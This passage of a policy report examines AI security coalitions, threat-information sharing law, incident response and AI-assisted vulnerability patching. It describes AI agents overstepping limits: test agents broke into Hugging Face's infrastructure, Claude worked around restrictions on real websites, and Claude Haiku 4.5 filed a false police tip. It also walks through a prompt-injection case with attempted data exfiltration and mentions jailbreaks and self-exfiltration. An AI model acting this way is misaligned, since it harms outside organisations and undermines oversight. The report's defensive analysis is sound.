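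CoSAI has a governing board, which handles strategy, budget and final approval of publications, and a technical steering committee, which directs the work. Each sponsoring organisation gets one vote on the board, whatever it pays. Annual dues, as listed in CoSAI's *Join Us*, depend mostly on size:

| Sponsor | Annual dues |
|---|---|
| Academic bodies, nonprofit trade associations, local agencies and national agencies of developing economies | $1,300 |
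| Firms with up to 9 staff | $2,600 |
| 10 to 99 staff | $6,300 |
| 100 to 499 staff | $12,500 |
| 500 to 1,999 staff | $19,000 |
| 2,000 staff or more | $31,500 |
| Premier sponsors | $70,000 |

In July 2025 CoSAI (2025) named eleven premier sponsors, who would pay a total of $770,000 a year at the listed price. Losing one would cost the coalition about as much in fees as losing 27 of the smallest firms.

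Votes on the board are equal, but under the committee rules of CoSAI (2024), amended in October 2025, only premier and founding sponsors may appoint their own member to the technical committee. That committee sets the plan for each area of work and votes on finished documents before the board does, so a premier fee buys earlier and closer influence over the content. The board must also appoint at least two committee members from outside the sponsors. One of them represents the committee on the board, so that no company votes there twice.

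Individual developers can contribute without paying or joining. Small changes pass by "lazy consensus", meaning that nobody objects during a comment period. For major changes, that period is at least seven working days. A finished document needs a majority of the technical committee and then the board's approval. OASIS requires fourteen days' notice before the board takes up a release, and the board's call for consensus lasts at least three days, so even an uncontested paper takes at least 17 days to approve.

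A formal specification has to meet a stricter test, which OASIS calls a Special Majority Vote. At least two thirds of all voting members must vote yes, and no more than a quarter may vote no. On a board of 40, that means at least 27 votes in favour and at most 10 against. Fourteen members could block a specification just by not voting, so attendance matters a good deal. CoSAI suspends a technical committee member's vote after two missed meetings in a row without notice or a substitute, and restores it once the member or a substitute has attended two in a row.

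CoSAI's first three workstreams covered the software supply chain, help for defenders, and risk governance. The supply-chain group set out to extend an existing system for recording how software was built, so that a buyer could check who trained a model and whether anyone had tampered with it since. The second group is working out which defences organisations should invest in as AI improves attacks. The third is producing a catalogue of risks and controls, with a checklist and a scorecard. CoSAI later added a workstream on AI agents.

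In its two-year review, CoSAI (2026) listed six main publications from September 2025 to May 2026. They include a method for signing AI models so that users can detect tampering, a framework for responding to AI incidents, and guidance on securing the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to outside tools and data. This is respectable output for a body that relies heavily on volunteers.

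There is much less evidence of adoption. The review names no organisation that has put the guidance into practice. The most popular of CoSAI's main repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub had 120 stars (roughly, bookmarks) and 40 copies. A better measure is statements of use, three of which OASIS requires before a specification can become a candidate for an OASIS Standard. The review mentions no CoSAI work at that stage. The published membership figures show no clear growth either. CoSAI counted more than 45 partner organisations in July 2025, and a later announcement that Meta had joined put the number at more than 40, according to SalesTechStar's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor*.

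Governments may take part in CoSAI, but they have no special authority. Some agencies qualify for the cheapest tier, and CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* mentions appointed technical committee seats for government bodies. Yet the two-year review names no government member. CoSAI's clearest official link to government is through the guidance group MOSAIC. Both CoSAI and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) take part in it, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026).

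### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum gives a few AI developers a private channel for warning each other about newly discovered ways to defeat their own models' safeguards, which they cannot do on a public mailing list. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still the only members in June 2026, according to *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), the Forum executive director's statement to a US House subcommittee.

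The Forum is legally a US business league, a form many trade associations use, but it has a policy against lobbying. Member fees fund it, and member representatives sit on its operating board. Frontier Model Forum's *Our purpose* describes the founders' plan to add an advisory board with a "diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", which the Forum still described as a future body in 2024. The current version of the Forum's *Our mission* mentions only the executive director and the operating board, so outsiders appear to have no formal voice.

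In March 2025 all the members signed an information-sharing agreement, after about a year of work by their experts and lawyers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. By signing together, the firms reduced the risk, seen in the ten-firm example, that the first to share would lose out. But sharing remains voluntary, so each firm can still withhold information.

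Eleven months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* announced that members had exchanged security flaws, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. It gave no counts and described no cases, so an outsider cannot tell whether the members exchange reports every day or twice a year, or whether all six contribute.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that train models on the outputs of American ones. This practice, called adversarial distillation, can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards, so the public has an interest in stopping it. It also takes business from the three companies. The case shows that the channel works when sharing protects a member's own product, which is the easiest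 test. A better test would be whether a member reports an embarrassing failure of its own.

The Forum publishes some of what its members learn. Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 briefs and five technical reports issued by the end of July 2026. The Forum also plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. This would help with the main weakness of a closed group, which is that attackers can turn to a capable developer that never received the warning.

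### The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure

Companies that run essential services have different worries from AI developers. Nine of them launched the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure on 25 February 2026: AIG, AT&T, Berkshire Hathaway Energy, Consolidated Edison, JPMorganChase, Lumen Technologies, Mastercard, Southern Company and Xcel Energy. The nonprofit grew out of a working group in which finance, energy and telecommunications executives had cooperated for more than a decade. Its members would have to keep services running during the kind of attack that AI makes easier, though the alliance is not specifically an AI body.

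Cuts to federal agencies helped prompt the Alliance's launch. Its leaders said in a profile carried by Utility Dive that companies had become good at planning within their own sectors but had no plan that joined the sectors. They are particularly concerned about a "polycrisis", such as a major cyberattack on a region already dealing with a natural disaster. Their annual exercises had shown that preparing for a hurricane in one area was little help when several emergencies happened at once.

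The Alliance wants to write a national protocol that sets out who makes the key decisions for infrastructure companies in an emergency. Over 18 months, its members also plan to map which services depend on each other, support government operations against attackers, and advise lawmakers. They are working with CISA to extend the agency's incident-response playbooks across sectors. The Alliance needs fewer members than CoSAI, but they must be senior enough to commit their companies in an emergency.

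### The roles of government

When an agency convenes companies, its legal support can matter as much as its invitation. Until 2025, the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council let US officials and company leaders meet privately without worrying about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. The Trump administration abolished the council with little explanation. The Department of Homeland Security was working on a replacement in May 2026, but companies could not get answers about it.

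As a member, a government agency contributes expertise and has roughly the same say as the other members. NIST fits this role easily because it is not a regulator. As a customer, a government can require its suppliers to follow the coalition's guidance, which may do more for adoption than publicity. As a funder, it can pay for members that could not otherwise afford to take part. As a regulator, it can make good practice compulsory and punish those who ignore it.

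Problems arise when one agency holds several of these roles. Frontier Model Forum (2026) suggests that a developer might voluntarily brief a regulator about a worrying new ability or early test results. Fear of punishment discourages such briefings, just as it discourages reports of near misses. Meserole raised a related problem when he asked Congress for clear guidance on when the public could obtain information that companies voluntarily give to agencies. Without that guidance, companies are likely to share only harmless information.

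An agency that funds a coalition has a different conflict of interest, because it has a reason to call the coalition a success. If it also buys from the members, it may hesitate to criticise their products. A regulator that votes on a coalition's standard and later writes it into law has, in effect, let the industry help draft its own rules before any public consultation.

It is safest to have the coalition convened by an agency with no power to punish the members. Where that is impossible, founders should get a written rule that officials who receive voluntary reports will not pass them to enforcement staff, except for reports of serious incidents that the law already requires companies to disclose. The choice of agency can also be contentious, as in the dispute over the US Treasury's leadership of Gold Eagle.

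### A founder's checklist, applied to the Alliance

The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure is young enough that its founders can still correct most of their choices.

- Does the host suit the work? Yes. A crisis plan contains details that attackers would like to read, so a private nonprofit makes more sense than a standards body with public records.
- Is anyone else already doing it? Possibly. The chief security officer of the health sector's ISAC warned that duplicating or bypassing the ISACs could confuse operators. About six weeks after the Alliance began, another nonprofit for coordination across sectors appeared, according to HSToday's *Amid Rising Cyber and Physical Threats, Center for Cross-Sector Coordination Launches* (2026). The two should agree in writing on who leads in a crisis.
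- Are the right members inside? Only partly. The founders come from finance, insurance, energy and communications, and none is a water utility or a hospital. The leaders intend to select members with resources to contribute and to consult smaller operators. Consultation may be enough for a research paper, but a protocol that decides whose power comes back first needs some of those operators at the table.
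- Who decides, and how fast? The founders announced membership tiers at the launch without explaining what vote each tier carries. They should settle this before the first emergency, along with the names of those who can act when there is no time for a vote.
- Who pays, and what does the money buy? A prospective member should ask for the price of each tier and check that a larger fee does not buy a higher place in the order of restoration.
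- Who may use the results? The Alliance plans to publish a paper on how the sectors depend on each other. It could put the general findings under an open licence and keep the maps of weak points private.
- What is the government's role? Government partners belong to a "community of interest" and are not described as full members, which keeps regulators out of the Alliance's decisions. But this leaves the companies without the antitrust protection and intelligence that closer federal involvement used to provide, as a former CISA official, Brian Harrell, pointed out. Until a replacement for the abolished council exists, the Alliance needs its own antitrust lawyers to approve what its members discuss.

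## Sharing threat information and responding to incidents

Much of the communication that a coalition's lawyers must approve concerns attacks that a member has just seen. A warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it in time, in a form they may legally keep and pass on. In January 2025 the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative published a playbook for sharing this kind of information about AI systems. It covers how companies can voluntarily report incidents and weaknesses and what CISA may do with the reports. CISA credited about 150 AI specialists, who took part in two exercises that Microsoft and Scale AI hosted.

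### One report, from detection to action

Suppose a power company uses an AI agent to read contractors' maintenance requests and schedule the work. An analyst sees that the agent tried to send network diagrams to an unfamiliar address and that a firewall blocked the transfer. The last request the agent read contained hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection.

The analyst's first job is to save the evidence. In an ordinary intrusion, the unfamiliar address might be the most useful clue, but here other companies will also need the hidden text, the model's name and version, the tools and data it could reach, and the order of its actions. The company should save all this before restarting the agent, because a model can respond differently to the same text next time, and the supplier may update the model overnight.

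Next the company decides what to share. The hidden text, the address and the time of the attempt would help other defenders. The company leaves out the diagrams because they would mostly help attackers. It also leaves out the name of the contractor whose email account the attacker used, because other companies only need to know that the account belonged to a contractor. US law requires a company to check for personal information not directly related to the threat, and to remove any it finds, before sharing.

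The report should then go to three places at once. The electricity sector's ISAC can warn other power companies. CISA can compare the report with reports from other sectors, and it accepts reports from companies outside the Collaborative. The model's developer can check whether the same text has reached other customers' agents, whose activity neither the ISAC nor CISA can see. A company that reports only to the government may therefore fail to alert the organisation best placed to stop the attack.

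Each copy of shared threat information needs a marking that shows how widely the recipient may share it. Most security teams use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that people follow by convention and that have no legal force of their own.

| Marking | Who may see it | Use in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Only the people who receive it | The name of an employee whom the company suspects of helping |
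| Amber + Strict | The recipient's own organisation | Details of the agent's access rights |
| Amber | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know | The full report to the developer and CISA |
| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not the public | The hidden text and address, for other power companies |
| Clear | Anyone | General advice once the attack is over |

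Cautious lawyers tend to mark reports too strictly. If the company marks everything Red, the recipient at another utility cannot pass the warning to the colleagues who run the network. It is better to split the report, sending a few lines marked Green immediately and sharing the sensitive details with fewer people.

Other power companies that receive the report search their records for the address and the text. The developer looks for other victims and tries to make the model resist the instructions. CISA can ask follow-up questions, contact likely targets and eventually publish advice. Someone should also tell the first company what came of its report, since a company that hears nothing back has little reason to spend time on another.

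A coalition can save the most time on the first report of an incident. Its members could agree that this report needs to include only what happened, when, which system was affected and whom to call. If lawyers have approved the form beforehand, legal review can take minutes, and members can send the remaining details later in the day.

### What became of the Collaborative

The playbook depends on people at CISA who can read a report, recognise its importance and call the right companies. In July 2025 the Collaborative lost most of its support staff when a contract with the consulting firm ICF expired. One anonymous source told Cybersecurity Dive that it went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10, and a second confirmed that it had lost over 100. The Collaborative had few federal employees, and the contractors wrote its memos, arranged its meetings and maintained its relations with more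 than 100 other agencies.

CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its operations but would not say what those steps were. The agency had lost about a third of its workforce by June 2026, according to *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026).

In February 2024, before the contract lapsed, outside security experts were already reducing their involvement, according to Business of Tech's *JCDC's Setback* (2024), which summarised reporting by Politico. They blamed mismanagement and feared a conservative backlash against people who worked with the agency. Such volunteers are hard to replace because they often share information with a person they trust rather than with an office.

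The design of the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), as described in CISA's *JCDC FAQs*, is still sensible. Membership doesn't affect a company's chances of winning federal contracts, so firms can't gain favour by joining. The Collaborative also leaves policy debates to other bodies, which keeps lobbyists away from the people handling incidents. But a company would be safer not relying on it alone for urgent reports, and could first send a test message and time the reply.

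### The legal cover

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the main US law that protects companies when they share warnings. People often call it "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA. It covers "cyber threat indicators", meaning information that describes or identifies a threat, such as a malicious address or a method of getting past a security control. It also covers defensive measures, such as a rule for blocking that address.

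A company that shares an indicator as the Act prescribes gains several protections. Nobody can successfully sue it for sharing. Competitors can exchange indicators and help each other respond without breaking federal antitrust law, though they still may not fix prices or organise a boycott. The public cannot use freedom-of-information law to obtain what a company gave an agency. Regulators may not use the indicator to take enforcement action against the company's lawful activities, although they may use it when writing rules for computer systems.

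The power company would still be responsible for the attack itself. If the agent had sent out customers' records, the customers could sue over poor security, and the company would still have to make any report that another law requires. The Act also doesn't require anyone to share a warning or act on one.

A company that shares threat information with the federal government generally has to use the channel that the Department of Homeland Security runs for this purpose, or talk to its own regulator, to be protected from lawsuits. An email to an official at another department may not qualify. Any new federal body that invites reports about AI should therefore explain, before it accepts any, whether reports sent to it qualify for this protection.

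The Act also does not cover everything that companies and officials say in meetings. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council protected those conversations until it was abolished. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in February that companies had not received confirmation that the council's planned replacement, ANCHOR, would offer the same protection.

Congress gave the 2015 Act an expiry date and has since kept it alive in short instalments.

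| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act reached its original expiry date and lapsed |
| Later in autumn 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 |
| Early 2026 | Congress moved the expiry date to 30 September 2026 |
| 2 September 2026 | A stopgap funding law moved it to 11 December 2026 |
| 8 December 2026 | House leaders released a funding bill with another short extension |

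On 8 December, the Act was three days from expiring. Sources disagree about how often it has lapsed. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports two lapses, while Matishak (2026), in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve under House spending bill*, wrote of "a handful of times".

Few people in Washington oppose the Act's main purpose. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. Banks, utilities and other industries want one through 2035, and they asked Congress to add it to the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has been the main obstacle. He insisted that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing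 law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). Paul is about to give up the chair, and Matishak expects Senator Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, to take over, so a longer renewal may become easier in 2027.

On 7 December the White House tried another approach, telling regulators to review their policies immediately and to "encourage voluntary and proactive information sharing", as Geller (2026) reported in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. Agencies have 12 months to boost sharing, and the aim is to ease companies' liability, according to Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat sharing*. The memo would be a poor substitute if the Act expired, because agencies can promise not to punish a company for what it reports, but a presidential memo cannot stop a customer or a competitor from suing.

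A coalition can prepare for the Act to lapse. The Act continues to protect information that companies shared while it was in force, so members should record the time of every report. They should also sign a contract with each other covering confidentiality and permitted uses, and ask their lawyers now which kinds of report they would still send without the Act. A contract cannot bind outsiders or bar an antitrust case, but it is better than each member improvising after the Act expires.

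### AI reports that may fall outside the Act

Congress wrote the Act for attacks on computer systems. Under its definition, a threat must be something that could harm the security of an information system or the data in it, and an action that only breaks a consumer's terms of service or licence agreement does not count. Some of the reports that AI developers most need to exchange do not fit this definition well.

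| Report | Does the Act probably apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stole a model's weights | Yes | This is unauthorised access to stored data |
| Hidden instructions made an agent leak files | Yes | The attacker got round a security control |
| A user got a chatbot to give dangerous advice | Doubtful | The user may only have broken the terms of service |
| A rival trained its model on another model's outputs | Doubtful | The same, unless the rival also used stolen accounts or similar means |
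| A test showed that a model could help someone make a biological weapon | No | The danger is not to a computer system |
| An agent submitted false information through a public web form | No | The form worked as its owner intended |

A court could view some of these cases differently, particularly if a developer argues that a model's safeguards are themselves a security control. Even so, a cautious lawyer will advise against relying on the Act in doubtful cases. The Frontier Model Forum's members agreed by contract to share several of these kinds of information, but the contract gives them no immunity from lawsuits by outsiders.

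Lawmakers could fix this by adding a definition of an AI threat that includes attempts to defeat a model's safeguards and results from tests of its dangerous abilities. This would reduce privacy, because evidence of misuse often consists of a person's conversations with a chatbot, which can reveal far more about that person than a malicious address does. A wider definition would need stricter rules on removing personal details and on what intelligence agencies and the police may do with the rest.

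### Whether sharing works

The most useful public audits concern Automated Indicator Sharing, a federal system that lets computers exchange threat indicators automatically. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security found that most indicators lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. Two years later the inspector general reported that use had fallen to its lowest level since 2017, partly because a federal agency that had supplied much of the data stopped sharing it over security concerns.

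These audits are evidence against judging a coalition by the number of indicators it sends. A list of a million addresses may be useless to a small utility if nobody explains what the attacker was doing, how confident the sender is or what to look for. The audits also show the danger of relying on one large contributor. But they cover only one automated channel, and a short message from an analyst the recipient knows may work much better.

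AI probably makes indicators less valuable on their own, because an attacker with a capable model can easily rewrite the hidden text in our example or use a new address for every target. A warning stays useful for longer if it explains that someone is hiding instructions in maintenance requests, and that the attack fails when the agent cannot send files outside the company. People usually have to write such warnings, although AI can help draft them.

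There is less evidence on the ISACs. Visner (2026), testifying for the Space ISAC, told a US House subcommittee that its members lead it and provide most of its money. It was founded in 2019 and covers cyberattacks, jamming, false signals, supply chains and space weather. It has agreements with several US agencies and with authorities in other countries. This structure is attractive because the members who need the warnings also control the budget, but it doesn't show whether the warnings arrive in time.

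The lapse in autumn 2025 offered a natural test of the legal cover. Experts had warned that sharing would stop. FDD reported that some companies said they would keep sharing, while others would not commit when asked. The law therefore seems to matter more to some companies than to others, but stated intentions are weak evidence. An ISAC could give Congress much better evidence by comparing the number and quality of its reports before, during and after a lapse.

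A coalition can collect evidence of whether its warnings help with fairly little effort. After a serious warning, it could ask each recipient whether it searched for the attack, found anything, and already knew about it. Suppose 40 members receive a warning, 30 search, three find the attacker, and one of those three already knew. The warning then helped two members catch an intrusion, and 10 members apparently did nothing with it. The coalition should also record how many hours passed between the first detection and the warning, because even an accurate warning can arrive too late to help.

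### The incidents of 2026

Security incidents usually involve an outsider attacking a company, but in 2026 AI developers also had to deal with agents that caused trouble for outsiders during the developers' own tests. In the most serious publicly known case, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face separately said that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its production infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears Sunset* (2026). The agent accessed a limited set of internal datasets and service credentials, which programs use to log in to each other.

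OpenAI had records of what its models did, and Hugging Face could see the effects on its own systems, so each company had information the other needed. A victim has to find out quickly which credentials the agent reached so it can replace them before anyone else uses them. It also needs to know that the intrusion came from a test that somebody can switch off, because otherwise it may spend days looking for a criminal group.

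On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed a different set of incidents, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

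In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, but Fortune reported that the police still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Publication came 70 to 100 days after the event, depending on its exact date in July.

The police were right to object, even though the tip did no known harm. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and two months is a long time to leave such an error uncorrected. OpenAI's September promise to disclose incidents within six to twelve days would speed up publication. But if that period starts only when a company discovers the incident, the promise would not reduce delays in discovery.

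A coalition could have shortened some of these intervals more than others. Detection depends mainly on the developer, which has the records of what its agent did. Members could agree to review every outside connection from a test within a day, and to treat any successful submission to a real website as an incident until someone has checked it. They could also set up a shared contact address where website owners can report strange automated behaviour, which would help when an owner notices a problem before the developer does.

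A coalition could help most with notifying the organizations affected by an incident. A developer may not know whom to call at a police department or a small company, and an unexpected message saying "our AI may have entered your system" looks like a scam. A coalition could keep a directory of contacts, verify the caller's identity and supply a standard notice that lists what the agent did, when, and what the recipient should check. Members' duty to notify has to cover organizations outside the coalition, such as the Philadelphia police.

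The 2015 Act would probably cover sharing technical details of the Hugging Face intrusion, which look like threat indicators, but probably not a false tip on a public form. The Act would not protect the developer in either case from a claim over the harm its agent had done. Lawyers may therefore advise a developer to say little to the victim, so members should promise in advance to send victims the basic facts within a fixed number of hours.

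### A fusion centre for AI threats

Hersman, who worries most about misuse other than cyberattacks, especially in biology, proposes an AI threat fusion centre. Fusion centres bring together analysts from different organisations to combine what they know. They became common in the United States after the attacks of September 2001.

To show how quickly AI is progressing, Hersman cites a benchmark on which models were outperforming 94% of expert virologists by 2025. Hersman acknowledges that the test measured knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon, but it does show that models are becoming more capable. A developer that finds such knowledge in a new model cannot easily tell how much it would help a real group make a weapon, while an intelligence agency may know what a group is missing but not whether a model could supply it.

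Hersman wants government and industry to build a relationship before a crisis forces them to. Similarly, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy suggested that the federal government collect information on AI risks at a single point, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued for sharing national-security intelligence with developers. Their agreement is some evidence of a real gap in information sharing, though the groups work in the same policy community and may share its assumptions.

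Developers have good reason to hesitate before sharing information with the government. Hersman admits that trust is low after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, and calls the government's conduct seemingly punitive and arbitrary. If officials can use what they learn at the centre to order another withdrawal, developers have a reason to share less. The usual remedy is a written barrier between those who receive reports and those who can punish, but it could not be absolute here because officials who learn of an immediate danger to life have to act.

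Secrecy could also make the centre useless to the people who change the models. A developer might have a few employees with security clearances who could not tell most of their colleagues what they had heard. Intelligence agencies sometimes deal with this by writing a second version of a report with the sources and methods removed. The centre would need to produce such versions routinely, with enough detail for engineers to test models against them.

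The record of earlier fusion centres is discouraging. After a two-year investigation of the state and local centres, a US Senate subcommittee reported in 2012 that much of the intelligence they sent to Washington was late or of poor quality. It could not identify a terrorist plot that this reporting had helped to stop. It also found reports that endangered people's civil liberties, a risk that would be larger at a centre with access to chatbot conversations. Supporters of the centres disputed the findings, and AI developers would bring technical knowledge that local police lack. Still, the precedent suggests that working in the same building is not enough to produce useful intelligence.

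The proposal is much stronger for biological misuse than for cyberattacks, where a new centre would compete with the ISACs, CISA and Gold Eagle for the same few experts. A small pilot on biological misuse, with a fixed end date and no access to users' conversations without a legal order, would test the idea with acceptable downsides.

### Agreeing on responses in advance

A company can know about a threat without knowing how others will respond to it. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers have planned carefully to prevent disasters but not to act together when prevention fails. Their safety policies specify which test results would lead them to tighten security or hold back a model, but give much less detail on incidents that involve several organisations, such as a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but then does nothing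 obviously dangerous.

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would trigger a response, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The registry's staff would check the plans for gaps and conflicting actions. The participants would then rehearse the plans and revise them after exercises and real incidents.

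Suppose a developer and a cloud company can stop an attacker only if both cut off the attacker's accounts. Each company loses 2 by acting, through lost business and complaints, and gains 5 if the attack is stopped. If the developer thinks the cloud company will act with probability *p*, acting is worth 5*p* − 2 to the developer on average, so it should act only if *p* is above 0.4. Without knowing the cloud company's plans, the developer might guess 0.3 and do nothing, and the cloud company might reason the same way. Sharing credible plans could raise both guesses above 0.4, even though each company's gains and losses stay the same.

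Mengesha would also let participants put up a bond, which they lose if they fail to act when their own trigger occurs. With a bond of *b*, the developer compares 5*p* − 2 with −*b*, so it should act whenever *p* is above (2 − *b*)/5. A bond of 1 lowers the confidence it needs to act from 40% to 20%, and a bond of 2 lowers it to zero. Other proposed incentives include easier regulatory treatment, access to public computing power and preference in government purchasing for those who file good plans.

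Publishing plans solves a different problem from free riding, so it would not help in the ten-firm example, where each firm does better by staying silent whatever the others do. Mengesha suggests that transparency may be enough to improve coordination substantially without legal commitments, which is plausible where companies need each other's help to succeed. Where companies benefit from free riding, most of the motivation to share has to come from the bond or the other incentives.

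The experimental evidence is also indirect. Mengesha cites games about climate change in which players stopped cooperating when they did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay. Companies could learn from a registry how others intend to respond, but not how close the danger is.

Mengesha writes that the registry could fail if the panel chooses the wrong scenarios, if participants file impressive plans that they cannot carry out, or if everyone relaxes because the plans exist. Companies could press for narrow scenarios that require little of them, while officials could press for broad ones that expand their powers. Filed plans would also interest attackers, since the listed triggers show how much someone can do without provoking a response. Mengesha therefore allows for restricted access, though this makes it harder for the public to judge the plans' quality.

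The minimum version needs only some scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises, so a coalition could start without waiting for a public authority. It could use the July incident as its first scenario. Each developer would write down how soon it would stop a test that had reached an outside system, who would call the system's owner and which records it would hand over. Likely victims would write down how they would verify the call and how fast they could replace their credentials. An exercise would then show whether the person named in the plan can be reached at night.

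### Encouraging operators to report AI-powered attacks

The US government's proposal was less developed in November 2026. President Trump's AI task force met on 12 November and discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure, such as banking, energy and emergency services, to report weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. EconoTimes, drawing on Reuters, reported that members also discussed national standards for how AI developers report safety incidents and share security information. The meeting produced no rule or new legal protection, but the White House memo to regulators followed less than four weeks later.

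Fear of legal consequences is an obstacle to incident reporting, and the task force was right to address it first. But its chair, Jay Clayton, had set up one subcommittee for incident reporting and another for law enforcement, so an operator may wonder whether the two will share its report. Before asking for reports, the task force should publish a rule on such sharing, with exceptions narrow enough for a company's lawyer to explain in a sentence.

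CISA was missing from public discussions of the task force, as Geller (2026) noted in both *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* and *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*. Experts told Geller that without the agency, the task force could struggle to work with infrastructure operators. CISA already knows many of those operators, and its department runs the reporting channel that protects companies from lawsuits under the 2015 Act. If the task force asks for reports through a new channel, companies could have less legal protection than before.

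Another difficulty is that operators asked to report "AI-powered attacks" will have to guess, because they usually cannot see whether a person or a model wrote the code. A bank under attack, for example, sees login attempts, malicious files and stolen data. Some operators will report every attack in case AI played a part, and others will report none because they cannot prove it did.

It would be better to ask operators to report what they can observe, such as an attack that adapts within seconds, an attack that sends individually written messages to hundreds of accounts, or any misuse of their own AI agents. Developers could then compare those reports with their records of suspicious use and say whether their models were involved. This would require an agreement on how quickly developers must answer and how much they may examine and reveal about a customer. It would also miss attacks that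 use open-weight models, because attackers can run those on private computers where no developer keeps a record.

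## Finding and fixing software flaws together

Fixing a flaw before attackers find it protects a company even from attacks that no AI developer can trace. Models like Claude Mythos Preview made flaws much easier to find in 2026, but somebody still has to check each one, write a fix and get people to install it. Many of the coalitions formed that year tried to speed up those later steps.

### From scan to installed fix

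Suppose a model scans an open-source library that thousands of products use to open image files, and flags a possible flaw that could let an attacker take over a computer with a specially made image. Users are safe only after seven steps.

| Step | Who usually does it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | AI developers, software companies, independent researchers | Very little, since a model can run many scans at once |
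| Validate | Security researchers who reproduce the flaw | Skilled people have to check each report |
| Remove duplicates | Whoever collects the reports | Finders keep unpatched flaws secret from each other |
| Report | The finder | Maintainers can absorb only so many reports |
| Write the fix | The maintainer or vendor | Volunteers have little time, and a hasty fix can break other software |
| Distribute | The maintainer, and companies that build the code into products | Some companies do not know that their product contains the library |
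| Install | Everyone who runs the software | A hospital or power plant cannot always stop its machines for an update |

Finders and maintainers usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it and publishing it only after a fix or an agreed delay. The usual delay has been 90 days. Secrecy protects users while the maintainer works on a fix, but two teams can then spend days on the same flaw without knowing it. A published flaw usually gets a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of known software flaws, so that a bank, for example, can check whether it runs the affected version.

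Speeding up one step only helps if the next step can keep up. If the library's volunteers can fix five flaws a week and receive ten valid reports, their backlog grows by five a week. If finders double their output to twenty reports, it grows by fifteen. A growing backlog is dangerous because an attacker could steal any report in it or rediscover the flaw.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, offering participants up to $100 million in credits for using its models and pledging $4 million to open-source security organisations, according to CryptoSlate's *Fed, Treasury warn banks*. Roughly 50 partners scanned software that they built or maintained themselves, so they were generally fixing their own code. Anthropic scanned open-source projects and had to persuade other people to fix the flaws it found.

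Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws after the first weeks. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla's result is the most convincing because the browser's own developers judged the flaws worth fixing and fixed them. The overall total is harder to assess because Anthropic did not say how many of those flaws the partners had repaired.

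In the open-source half, Mythos Preview scanned more than 1,000 projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws, rating 6,202 of them high or critical. By 22 May, reviewers, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws rated high or critical. They reproduced each flaw, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a report for the maintainer. They found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 deserved a high or critical rating. The model was therefore more reliable at finding flaws than at rating their severity.

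By then, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. Serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. Some maintainers were already coping with a flood of poor AI-written reports from other people and asked Anthropic to slow down.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including power, water, healthcare and communications providers. Each had to meet security requirements before getting access to the model. The expansion partly answered the complaint that the first partners were mostly large technology firms and banks. But Anthropic was still choosing organisations with very wide reach. It estimated that, for most partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people. A small water utility would benefit mainly when its suppliers fixed their products.

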